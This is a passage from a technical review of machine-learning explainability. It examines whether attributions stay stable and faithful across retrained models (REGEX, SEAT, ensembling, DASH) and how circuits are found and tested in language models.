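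This test's results for integrated gradients are less reliable, because the REGEX figures are identical to those for input times gradient in all 18 combinations of training and test data, down to the standard deviations. One set may have been copied from the other by mistake.

### Agreement between four initializations

For the seed test, Li and colleagues trained four REGEX models and four ordinary ones. Within each group, the models differed only in their initial parameters. Following Zafar and colleagues, they compared the top 25% of tokens for each pair of models and also compared each model with an untrained one. They used scaled attention as the only explainer, and repeated the test with a larger encoder, RoBERTa-large.

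| Initializations compared | BERT, ordinary | BERT, REGEX | RoBERTa-large, ordinary | RoBERTa-large, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| **Mean of six pairs** | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
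| **Mean with untrained model** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

REGEX raised the mean top-k Jaccard by about 0.13 with both encoders, and agreement improved for all 12 pairs. For two lists of ten tokens, a rise from 0.36 to 0.49 means sharing about 6.6 tokens instead of 5.3. Agreement with the untrained model stayed the same, so the margin by which agreement between seeds exceeded that baseline nearly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.30 for BERT and from 0.17 to 0.31 for RoBERTa-large. This supports the method, because an explainer that had merely stopped responding to training would also have agreed more with the untrained model.

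The six pairs come from only four models, however, so one unusual model affects three pairs. When one initialization is left out at a time, the gain for BERT is 0.09 without initialization 1, 0.21 without 2, 0.13 without 3 and 0.11 without 4. For RoBERTa-large, it ranges from 0.11 to 0.19. The spread of the BERT values implies a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the gain for BERT is about twice its standard error. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing because RoBERTa-large shows it too, but its size is uncertain.

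REGEX also does not seem to have made all the models agree. Agreement averaged 0.55 among BERT models 1, 3 and 4, but only 0.43 between model 2 and the others. Li and colleagues warn that agreement remained low, with half of the comparisons below 0.5. On average, a third of the reasons listed for a loan applicant or a patient would still change.

It is also unclear how widely the result applies. Li and colleagues do not name the dataset they used for the seed test, and REGEX's effect on faithfulness was quite different for film reviews and Amazon reviews. Zafar and colleagues compared only texts that both models labelled alike, but Li and colleagues do not mention doing this. If REGEX models agree more often on the label, their attributions could overlap more for that reason alone.

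The choice of explainer also matters, because REGEX trains attention directly and penalizes gradients, and scaled attention is computed from both. A result for SHAP or LIME, which REGEX does not target, would be better evidence of whether the models had come to rely on the same words.

### Which losses raised the faithfulness scores

Li and colleagues concluded from the seed test that making explanations more faithful can make them agree better between initializations. But they compared only two training methods, and REGEX changed several things at once. Any two outcomes that were both higher under REGEX would show the same pattern, even if neither affected the other.

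An ablation that removes parts of the method helps narrow down the cause of the faithfulness gain. It covers only SST, and every version in the table also includes the classification loss.

| Training on SST | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Sufficiency, DeepLIFT | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 90.1 |
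| With attention loss | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 90.6 |
| With both robustness losses | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 85.2 |
| With all losses (REGEX) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 89.7 |

The robustness losses alone produced 70% to 88% of the full gain on these four scores. On its own, the attention loss, the only part that uses explanations, barely changed sufficiency and lowered comprehensiveness. It had a larger effect when combined with the other losses, especially for plain attention, whose comprehensiveness was 0.27 with the robustness losses and 0.41 with all the losses.

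The gain also doesn't seem to depend on training attention to match a particularly faithful explanation. When Li and colleagues trained attention to match plain gradients instead of integrated gradients, the sufficiency of scaled attention was 0.70, slightly higher than with REGEX. The way they turned each token's vector of integrated gradients into one score mattered more. Averaging the vector's entries instead of taking its length reduced sufficiency to 0.47, lower than with ordinary training.

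In the ablations, adding robustness losses did not always improve explanation scores. DeepLIFT's sufficiency was 0.42 with the attention loss alone, but 0.31 or 0.32 when one of the two robustness losses was added. Li and colleagues suggest that the two losses interact, that the scores vary between runs, or that unfamiliar inputs distort the scores. The version with both robustness losses but no attention loss was the least accurate, and its F1 score had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, compared with 0.05 for the full method.

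None of these versions went through the seed test, so the ablation doesn't show which losses made the attributions more stable. The obvious next step would be to measure both outcomes for each version.

### Smoother models as a common cause

The robustness losses produced most of the faithfulness gain, so they may also have produced the stability gain. Both losses penalize models whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly, which makes the models smoother. Smoothness could raise both faithfulness and stability without either affecting the other, as a simple calculation shows.

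Suppose a word's gradient score has a part that is the same for every seed and a ripple that differs from seed to seed. Let S and W be the standard deviations of these two parts across words. If the ripples are independent, the correlation between two seeds' scores is

$$r_{\text{seeds}}=\frac{S^2}{S^2+W^2}$$

Deleting a word is a large change to the input, and small ripples largely cancel over such a distance. The effect of a deletion then depends mainly on the shared part, and its correlation with the gradient scores is

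$$r_{\text{deletion}}=\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+W^2}}$$

If the ripples are as large as the shared part, these correlations are 0.50 and 0.71. If smoother training halves the ripples, they rise to 0.80 and 0.89. Faithfulness and stability both improve because the ripples shrink, but someone who saw only the scores before and after training might conclude that better faithfulness had improved stability.

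Smoothness can also make the models themselves more alike, because the gradient loss in REGEX favours, among models that make the same predictions, those that rely equally on interchangeable features.

Ripples cannot explain everything, though. Integrated gradients average the gradient over a long path, so ripples should affect them less than they affect input times gradient. But with ordinary training on SST, the two methods had almost the same sufficiency scores, 0.41 and 0.40, which were barely higher than the random ranking's 0.38.

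REGEX might also produce stability through its attention loss. Li and colleagues scored each token by the length of its vector of integrated gradients. Zafar and colleagues found overlap with untrained models, which suggests that such scores partly reflect the shared encoder. A model that learns to match its attention to these scores may therefore pick up a pattern common to all seeds. Comparing it with an untrained model might not reveal this, because the untrained model's attention may never have learned to match anything.

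Li and colleagues argue more broadly that a model's robustness and the quality of its explanations are connected, and a common cause fits that view well. They say that their evidence is empirical and that the link still needs a theoretical explanation. The narrower claim that the rise in faithfulness produced the rise in stability is doubtful.

#### Robustness training for student models

If smoothness makes attributions more stable, robustness training should stabilize them even without a loss term for explanations. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) tests this on networks that predict from students' online activity whether they will pass a course. For each course, the networks were trained with five seeds in the ordinary way and with two kinds of adversarial training, which add inputs designed to mislead the network. The test measured how much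 each feature's importance varied across seeds.

Adversarial training clearly reduced the variation on two courses with a counterfactual explainer, which searches for small changes to a student's data that would alter the prediction. On two other courses only one of the two kinds of adversarial training helped, and on another neither did. The gains did not extend to SHAP and LIME. On a linear algebra course, adversarial training made both explainers' attributions more variable, but that course had only 214 students, and the networks predicted their results poorly.

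Explainer noise may have hidden some improvement, since SHAP and LIME varied considerably even when the network stayed fixed. The gains with the counterfactual explainer may reflect sparser attributions rather than better agreement between networks. On one course, the share of features that received a non-negligible score fell from 18% to 5%. Suppose each network picked its important features at random and gave each the same score h. A feature's standard deviation across seeds would be h√(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of features picked. With the same drop in q, the standard deviation would fall from 0.38h to 0.22h, or by 43%, even though the networks agreed only by chance. A measure of overlap would be needed to distinguish agreement from sparsity. The test also did not measure faithfulness.

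#### Do robust models rely on the same features?

Research on image classifiers better supports the idea that robust models rely on similar features. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared networks with different architectures at several levels of adversarial training. For each network, they altered an unrelated image until the network's representation of it nearly matched that of a chosen target image. The altered image should then contain the features of the target that this network uses, and little else. A network that relies on different features should fail to recognize the target in the altered image.

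On these altered images, networks with more adversarial training agreed better in their predictions and internal representations. But the altered images from ordinary networks looked almost identical to the unrelated image they started from, so ordinary networks may have disagreed because each responded to its own imperceptible perturbations. Adversarial training is meant to remove this weakness.

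On normal images, by contrast, the networks' predictions agreed less as adversarial training increased, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain the drop. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer and reduced it by retraining that layer. Networks can thus use more similar features and still weigh them differently. Attributions explain the final prediction, so they can differ between such networks even when the earlier layers are similar. The study did not compare attributions or vary the seed alone, so it supports only part of the common-cause explanation.

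### Other training methods aimed at faithfulness

The REGEX seed test appears to have no published replication. Several other methods also train models to have more faithful explanations, but their published results do not include agreement between attributions from different seeds.

The method most similar to REGEX is saliency-guided training. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) developed it for images, text and time series. It masks the features with the smallest gradients and trains the model to give the same output with and without the masking. REGEX borrows the masking but uses integrated gradients to choose the tokens and compares attention instead of outputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge they could have included saliency-guided training as a baseline.

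On film reviews, saliency-guided training raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.265 to 0.306 and reduced the sufficiency drop, for which lower is better, from 0.054 to 0.002. On a fact-checking dataset, the changes were no larger than 0.001. Ismail and colleagues give only one set of scores for a random ranking, so readers cannot tell whether the new training also raised the random scores, as REGEX did on the Amazon reviews. They also tested the method on synthetic time series with known informative features. It helped convolutional networks find those features with most explainers, but on Transformers, which REGEX uses, it often made no difference or did harm. They ran every experiment five times and published averages, so they had the models they would have needed for a seed test.

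Another approach is to train a model to handle missing words. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, inputs with missing features are unfamiliar to a normally trained model, so its random initial weights, which can change when it is retrained, influence both the explanations and the scores used to judge them. Training on such inputs should reduce this influence, because the data then determine how the model responds to them.

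Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) put a version of this into practice in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. During fine-tuning, they leave half the texts in each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each of the others. They then use a statistical test to check that masked texts are in-distribution for the model. Their faithfulness test also avoids the problem with random rankings in REGEX, because it counts an explanation as faithful only if masking the top tokens harms performance more than masking random ones. Across 16 datasets, explainers that work by masking tokens became consistently more faithful.

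The theoretical case for improving stability is stronger for this method than for REGEX, because randomly hiding features can leave only one best solution for training to reach, whatever the seed. The experiments used five seeds, and the published results show how the faithfulness scores varied between them, but not whether the same tokens ranked highest each time.

The same gap exists for classifiers that use only the words an explainer selects. Li and colleagues trained these classifiers with five seeds, and the F1 score for scaled attention on SST had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. But F1 would also be stable if the selected words changed from run to run and were equally informative.

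At a larger scale, the 2026 language model Steerling-8B includes masking in its pretraining. Madsen and colleagues pretrained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, which makes repeated runs very expensive. They track four interpretability measures as their models grow. These cover how the models represent and use human-understandable concepts, and none compares runs with different seeds. It would be cheaper to look for an effect in small models trained the same way.

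Some methods described as improving faithfulness address stability under changes to the input instead. One such method, for image classifiers, adds noise to an image and then uses a second model to remove it before classification. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, broadly reproduced its benefits under attack, but noted that the method's definition of a faithful model emphasizes stability alone. They used pretrained classifiers and one random seed, so their results do not show the effects of retraining.

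## Making explanations stable first, and what happens to faithfulness

REGEX is designed to make explanations faithful, and any gain in retraining stability is a by-product. Other methods target stability directly, either by changing how a single model learns or by averaging over many models. With averaging, unlike with REGEX, the attribution a user sees may no longer describe the model that made the decision.

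### A stable replacement for attention

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, propose "stable and explainable attention", a set of weights that a text classifier uses in place of its ordinary attention weights. This is a model-side change, since the new weights take part in the prediction. If w stands for the ordinary weights and w̃ for the replacement, w̃ must meet three conditions for every text x:

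- The prediction y(x, w̃) stays close to y(x, w), the prediction with ordinary attention.
- The k words with the highest weights are mostly the same under w̃ as under w.
- Adding any small vector δ to w̃ hardly changes the prediction.

Hu and colleagues combine the conditions into one min-max objective:

$$\min_{\tilde w}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D\bigl(y(x,\tilde w),\,y(x,w)\bigr)+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{top-}k}(w,\tilde w)+\lambda_1\max_{\|\delta\|\le R}D\bigl(y(x,\tilde w),\,y(x,\tilde w+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

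D measures the difference between two predictions. L compares the two sets of weights on their top seven words. It replaces the overlap of the lists, which gradient descent can't optimize directly. The inner maximization finds the δ of length at most R that changes the prediction most, and the outer minimization adjusts w̃ until even that δ has little effect.

The last term makes predictions less sensitive to changes in the attention weights, but it does not make the weights from two seeds agree. Hu and colleagues argue that robustness to every perturbation implicitly covers the changes caused by a new seed. However, the term can also reduce faithfulness. They describe the ideal case as one in which no δ of any size affects the prediction, but then the prediction would not depend on the attention weights, so the weights could not explain it.

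SEAT was tested across seeds only after training, and the test was small. Hu and colleagues retrained a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights of one base model and those of the others. On three datasets of short texts, the divergences were smaller and varied less with SEAT than with ordinary attention. They give exact figures for one sentence, "This film is just plain horrible", using BERT, where the divergence between seeds was 0.008 with ordinary attention and 0.0000065 with SEAT.

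A small divergence does not guarantee that the same words rank highest, because divergence also shrinks when the weights become more even. For a three-word text, the weights (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) have a divergence of 0.45, while (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) have a divergence of 0.0001. In both pairs, the top word changes from the first to the third.

The second condition also limits how much the top words can stabilize. On two datasets, the top-seven lists under SEAT and under ordinary attention overlapped by 93%. If each seed's SEAT weights are meant to match that seed's ordinary attention, a word on two seeds' SEAT lists must also be on both ordinary lists, with exceptions of about 7% for each seed. SEAT could therefore raise the share of top-seven words that two seeds have in common by at most about 14 percentage points. If every seed's SEAT weights were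 instead meant to match the same base model, the seeds would agree because they had the same target.

SEAT's deletion scores are better than its seed test. Across three encoders and four datasets, it raised comprehensiveness and reduced the sufficiency drop in all 12 combinations, with almost no loss of accuracy. (Some comprehensiveness scores exceed 6, which a difference between two probabilities cannot do, so they must be on another scale.) An ablation on SST separates the effects of the two added terms:

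| Terms added to ordinary attention | Comprehensiveness, recurrent network | Comprehensiveness, two-way LSTM | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Sufficiency drop, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.74 | 5.18 | 0.003 | 0.310 |
| Resistance to δ | 5.28 | 2.22 | 0.002 | 0.280 |
| Top-k overlap | 5.94 | 5.17 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| Both | 6.02 | 5.44 | 0.497 | 0.019 |

On its own, the resistance term lowered comprehensiveness with all three encoders, as one would expect if predictions had come to depend less on attention. Most of the improvement for BERT appeared once the top-k term was included. That term keeps the list of top words nearly the same, so the higher score is unlikely to come from better-chosen words. More probably, removing those words came to change the model's predictions more. Scores for a random ranking would help to check this.

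Hu and colleagues conclude that greater stability makes an explanation more faithful. This follows partly from their definition of faithfulness, which includes stability. The deletion scores are separate evidence, but the ablation does little to show that the stability term alone improved them.

### Averaging the weights of one network

Madhyastha and Jain (2019) found large differences in attention between seeds and proposed a way to reduce them. During training, their method keeps a running mean of the network's weights, updated after every batch of examples. At the end of each pass through the data, it replaces the current weights with the mean and continues training. A second version updates the mean only when the weights have just moved further than they did in recent steps.

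In one of their examples, both versions reduced the relative entropy between different seeds' attention weights by about 60%. Like the divergence in the SEAT study, relative entropy falls when attention becomes more even. But with the second version, the top 20% of words under input gradients and LIME also agreed better across seeds. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so its better agreement suggests that the networks behaved more alike. Attention also became more stable in a repetition with 100 seeds.

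The paper's headline figure of 72% refers to the fall in the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds. On a set of tweets, for example, it fell from 2.65 to 0.54 percentage points for convolutional networks. Accuracy itself usually held steady or rose slightly, though it dropped from 87.4% to 85.9% on the diabetes records.

Averaging within a run can remove the random movement of the weights from one batch to the next. It can't make two runs agree if they have settled on different solutions, such as a model that uses only Celsius and one that uses only Fahrenheit. The mean also includes weights from the first batches, which may keep each network closer to its starting point. Every network started with the same pretrained word vectors, so some of the extra agreement could come from those vectors. A comparison with untrained models would help test this.

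The method produces a single network that makes the predictions, so its attributions can be faithful to the deployed model. Madhyastha and Jain did not measure whether they are.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. Its attributions should vary less between training runs because much of the variation between the individual models cancels out. If single models' attributions have an average pairwise correlation of r, the averages of two separate sets of M models have a correlation of about

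$$\frac{Mr}{1+(M-1)\,r}$$

A correlation of 0.25 between single models, as on the German credit data, would rise to about 0.83 between averages of 15. The formula applies whether or not the attributions are right, so averaging would also make an explainer that is wrong about every model more stable, as long as its results vary independently from one model to the next.

#### Sampling 1,000 networks

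Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested this on five financial datasets in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*. For each dataset, they trained 1,000 neural networks that differed only in their initial weights. They kept the order of the training data fixed and used no dropout or weight decay, to avoid narrowing the range of explanations. They then drew 50 ensembles with no networks in common and compared every pair.

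Their strictest measure is the chance that a person keeps the same top five features, with the same signs, when a lender switches from one model to another. With input gradients on a dataset called Give Me Some Credit, the median chance rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of up to 20. Stability was harder to achieve on other datasets. On home equity loan data, the chance was about 0% for single networks, and it took an ensemble of 12 to reach roughly 40%.

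Training and running 12 or 20 networks is expensive, so Ley and colleagues also tried two ways of getting more variety from fewer. Weight perturbation makes many copies of a trained network, adds random noise to one layer of each copy and averages their outputs. Mode connectivity uses the fact that a curve of nearly constant loss often joins two trained networks with weights ω₁ and ω₂:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\omega_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2\omega_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

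Training adjusts θ to keep the loss low along the whole curve. Each value of t then gives another usable network for the ensemble with little extra computation. The table shows the average chance of keeping the same five features and signs under DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks. Each ensemble started from four trained networks.

| Dataset | Single network | Plain ensemble | With perturbation | With connecting curves | With both |
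|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 18% | 39% | 44% | 51% | 55% |
| German credit | 11% | 27% | 32% | 22% | 27% |
| Adult income | 63% | 75% | 77% | 79% | 81% |
| Default credit | 29% | 54% | 54% | 58% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 39% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 62% |

Most of the gain came from plain ensembling. The additions helped most on the home equity data, where the combination raised the chance from 39% to 55%. On German credit, the connecting curves did worse than a plain ensemble.

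In one preliminary test, as Ley and colleagues increased the noise in the weights, the explanations sometimes kept growing more alike while accuracy fell. They therefore chose noise levels that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. They report only agreement and accuracy, so we can't tell from the study whether the ensembles' explanations were more faithful than those of single networks. But they explain the ensemble itself, so if a lender also uses it to make decisions, the explanation and the decision come from the same model.

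#### Voting and abstaining

In the selective ensembles of Black and colleagues, each model votes for a label, and the ensemble gives no answer when the vote is too close. A binomial test compares the two leading labels, and the ensemble answers only if a split at least that uneven would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time. With five models, even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time, so the ensemble never answers. With ten models and two labels, at least nine models must agree.

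For a given input, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a label other than the one most retrained models would predict. In the experiments, no two selective ensembles of ten or more models gave conflicting labels for any test input. However, the ensembles sometimes abstain, so some people get no answer. With 20 models, this happened for 1% to 4% of inputs on six datasets and for 16.5% on German credit.

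Black and colleagues explain an ensemble by averaging its members' gradients towards the majority label. Ensembles that never abstained roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures. Letting them abstain helped further on datasets where the models disagreed most, such as German credit, but part of that gain comes from leaving out the hardest cases.

An average of gradients across an ensemble is faithful to the models' average score, but it can be stable and still misrepresent their majority vote. Suppose nine of ten models score applicants by 0.1 × income and the tenth by 2 × savings, where a positive score is a vote to approve. All ten approve an applicant with a value of 1 on both features. The average gradient is 0.09 for income and 0.20 for savings, so savings ranks first. But changing savings to −1 flips only one vote and the ensemble still approves, while changing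 income to −1 flips nine and the ensemble rejects.

### DASH and averaging attributions

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) averages SHAP values over many separately trained models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) developed it in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* for boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it. If an early tree happens to split on one of two correlated features, the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to split on the same feature, so a small chance difference at the start can grow into a large difference in importance. In simulations, importance became more concentrated on one feature as a single model gained trees, but not when the same number of trees was spread over independent models.

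The full procedure trains 200 models with different settings and restricts each tree to 10% to 50% of the columns, which forces the models to use different features. It keeps the models that perform nearly as well as the best one, selects up to 30 that differ most in the features they use, and averages their SHAP values.

Caraker and colleagues ran each method 50 times and took the average rank correlation between the resulting feature rankings. On simulated data with groups of features correlated at 0.9, DASH scored 0.977, compared with 0.958 for the best single model. Plain averaging over seeds also scored 0.977, so DASH's selection of models added nothing there. Selection did help on the breast tumour data, where the best single model scored 0.376, plain averaging 0.862 and DASH 0.925. That comparison is harsh on the single model, though, because each repetition chose the best of 30 settings,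 so the settings could change as well as the seed.

Running SHAP more carefully on one model cannot replace averaging over several models. In a separate simulation by Caraker and colleagues, correlated features changed order in 18.7% of comparisons between single models. Repeating SHAP on resampled data left this rate almost unchanged at 18.8%, while averaging over 25 models reduced it to 3.7%.

#### An example with income and savings

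Imagine five loan models that are equally accurate. Each scores an applicant as a × income + (1 − a) × savings, with both features standardized, but training gave each model a different a. For an applicant who is one standard deviation below average on both features, every model returns the same score of −1. The SHAP values differ:

| Model | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
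| 2 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| 3 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| **Average** | −0.46 | −0.54 |

The averages are not exactly equal, so DASH needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap between two features by its standard error. Here the gap is 0.08 and its standard error is 0.19, which gives 0.43. A ratio below 1.96 counts as a tie, so the applicant would learn that income and savings matter about equally.

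More models could break the tie if one feature really does matter slightly more on average. To put the two in the right order with 95% probability, the number of models must be at least

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is again the average gap and σ its standard deviation. The values in the example give 73 models. For the two most easily confused features of the breast tumour data, the formula gives about 120. There, averages of 25 models still reversed the order 29.8% of the time, although the reversals had disappeared by 50.

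#### Averaging models or averaging their attributions

Shapley values are linear in the model's output, so averaging signed SHAP values across models gives exactly the SHAP values of a model that averages their outputs, provided the same background data is used throughout. In the loan example, the averaged model is 0.46 × income + 0.54 × savings, and DASH describes it perfectly.

This equality no longer holds if we take the absolute value of each model's SHAP values before averaging. The first-mover study averages signed values, but Caraker and colleagues define DASH in their later theory as the average of absolute values. If a feature contributes +0.3 in half of the models and −0.3 in the other half, the absolute version gives it an importance of 0.3, even though the feature contributes nothing to a model that averages their outputs.

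*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) notes that a feature's average importance across several models can differ from its importance in their ensemble. The two temperature models illustrate this. Replacing the Celsius reading with its average raises the mean squared error by 1 for the model that uses it and by 0 for the other, an average of 0.5. The same replacement raises the error of an ensemble that averages their outputs by only 0.25. For learning about the data, the paper favours explaining the ensemble, because averaging importances reduces their variance but not the bias from each model's errors.

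### The deployed model and the typical model

Whether an average attribution is faithful depends on which model makes the decisions. If the lender in the example scores applicants with the average of its five models, the explanation is correct, since raising the applicant's income to the average would improve the score by 0.46. If the lender uses only model 1, the score would improve by 0.70. The average attribution then understates the role of income and does not show that income mattered more than savings.

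Caraker and colleagues say that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged and alters only how people explain it. DASH explains the average of what training tends to produce rather than the deployed model itself, so it is neither an explainer-side nor a model-side improvement on that model.

Averaging attributions over more models makes an explanation more stable but less faithful to the deployed model. Suppose each model's attribution is correct, and let V be the variance of the attributions across training runs, summed over the features. The expected squared distance between two explanations, each averaged over its own M models, is 2V/M. If the deployed model is one of the M, the expected squared distance between the average and that model's own attribution is (1 − 1/M)V.

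| Models averaged | Squared distance between two runs' explanations | Squared distance from the deployed model's own attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 V | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 V | 0.80 V |
| 25 | 0.08 V | 0.96 V |

Explainer noise can reverse the result. If every attribution contains independent noise with variance N, the expected squared error is N for a single explanation of the deployed model and (1 − 1/M)V + N/M for the average. The average has the smaller error only if N is greater than V. That could happen when a sampling-based explainer uses few samples and the models are very similar. But the user could also reduce the noise by running the explainer longer on the deployed model, with no loss of faithfulness.

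The measure that Caraker and colleagues call accuracy does not capture this drawback, because it compares attributions with an equal split of credit within each group of correlated features, which is the split DASH is designed to produce. They acknowledge that a single model may use only one feature of a correlated pair, and that it is then legitimate to give that feature all the credit.

Caraker and colleagues defend the loss of detail by arguing that retraining could reverse the order of interchangeable features anyway. But even if that order is arbitrary, it is still a fact about the model. If a lender deploys model 1, income counts for more than savings in every decision the model makes, whatever another seed would have produced. For tasks such as debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues themselves advise showing the model's own SHAP values, labelled as unstable, next to the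 DASH average.

A lender can avoid the conflict by deploying a model that already averages, such as a random forest. On the breast tumour data, the forest's own SHAP rankings had a stability of 0.922, almost as high as DASH, and those rankings describe the model in use. However, the forest may be less accurate. On California house prices, it was more stable than DASH (0.998 against 0.978), but its typical prediction error was 0.517, compared with 0.452 for the averaged boosted models.

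Caraker and colleagues doubt the forest's explanations of the tumour data because removing features had little effect (an ablation score of 0.005, compared with 0.143 for DASH). This is weak evidence against the explanations, since a model that spreads its reliance over redundant measurements scores low on deletion tests even when its attributions are correct.

Some users, like the biologist looking for genes to test, do want to know about the typical model. An auditor may be examining a lender's whole training process, including models the lender has not yet deployed. Caraker and colleagues make this distinction and present DASH as an explanation of what a class of models learns. For these purposes, the average attribution across models is the right one to use, and a single model's attribution is one noisy observation of it.

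A rejected applicant may need both explanations. The deployed model's own attribution gives the reason for the decision, but the average attribution is a better guide if the applicant plans to reapply after the lender retrains. When the average includes many models, its expected squared distance from the next model's attribution is about V, compared with 2V for the old model's attribution.

Even then, the average can mislead without a measure of spread. If half of the models use only income and the other half only savings, the average gives the two features equal weight, and an applicant might improve both a little when only one will affect the next model's decision. The diagnostic that Caraker and colleagues supply with DASH divides the standard deviation of a feature's SHAP values across models by its average importance. For income, this ratio would be 0.45 in the five-model example and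 about 1 when the models are split between income and savings.

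## Evidence from circuits and learned features in language models

The explanations so far score a model's inputs, but researchers also explain language models in terms of their internal parts. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, usually the connections between its units, that reproduces one behaviour, such as choosing between singular and plural verbs. It is faithful if the model behaves much the same when only the circuit responds to the input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal values, called activations, from a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An SAE is faithful if the rebuilt activations can replace the originals without changing the model's predictions.

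Researchers can repeat a study of circuits or learned features with new example texts, a new run of the explainer (for a sparse autoencoder, this means training it again), or a retrained language model. Only the last tests whether explanations remain stable when the model is retrained, and most studies keep the language model fixed.

### How researchers find a circuit

The search starts from pairs of texts that call for different answers, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". Let M be the probability the model gives to singular verbs minus the probability it gives to plural ones. The importance of a connection e is the change in M when the model reads the first text, x, but e carries the value it would have had for the second text, x′:

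$$S(e)=M\bigl(x;\,e\text{ as in }x'\bigr)-M(x)$$

Calculating the scores exactly requires a separate run of the model for every connection and every pair of texts, so most researchers estimate them from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the difference between the connection's two values. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient along a path between the two texts, much as integrated gradients do. Researchers then average the scores over many pairs and keep the connections with the largest averages.

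Testing a circuit means holding every connection outside it at its value for x′ while changing the input from x′ to x. Faithfulness is the resulting change in M divided by the change in M for the full model. If M goes from −0.5 to 0.6 in the full model and from −0.5 to 0.49 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.99/1.10 = 0.90.

### New example texts, same model

A circuit depends on the sample of texts used to find it, so it may change with the sample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this change in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the texts in three ways and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index of their connections.

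| Change to the texts | Mean overlap of circuits | Outputs that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling with replacement (100 times) | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits with 20 connections each have about 14 in common. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

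The more stable circuits in the table also reproduce the model better, but the rows do not cover the same tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the texts for verb agreement, and on that task one Llama model's circuits gave a different output from the full model about three-quarters of the time. Oddly, resampling one dataset also changed the circuits more than switching to a new dataset did.

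A connection's score varies across texts partly because approximations such as edge attribution patching (EAP) add noise, and partly because the connection's true importance differs from one text to the next. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across texts was often close to half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean.

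Averaging over more texts reduces the effect of both kinds of variation on the final circuit. Suppose the scores of two connections vary independently across texts, with averages of 1.00 and 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each. The less important connection ranks higher 39% of the time with 100 texts, but only 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

#### A more stable explainer with similar faithfulness

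Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to make circuits more stable by improving the scores. Let a₀, …, a_K be a connection's values at K + 1 points on the path from x′ to x, and g_k the gradient at each point. EAP-IG and their method, CEAP, combine them differently:

$$S_{\text{EAP-IG}}=(a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k,\qquad S_{\text{CEAP}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

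EAP-IG weights the gradients at all steps equally, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the connection's value moves at that step. For example, say connection A carries x² and adds the square of that value to the output, while connection B carries x and adds 0.8x. As x goes from 0 to 1, A changes the output by 1 and B by 0.8. With many steps, EAP-IG scores A at 0.67 and B at 0.8, which reverses their order. CEAP scores them at 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP's scores always preserve the order when the output is a sum of separate branches like these.

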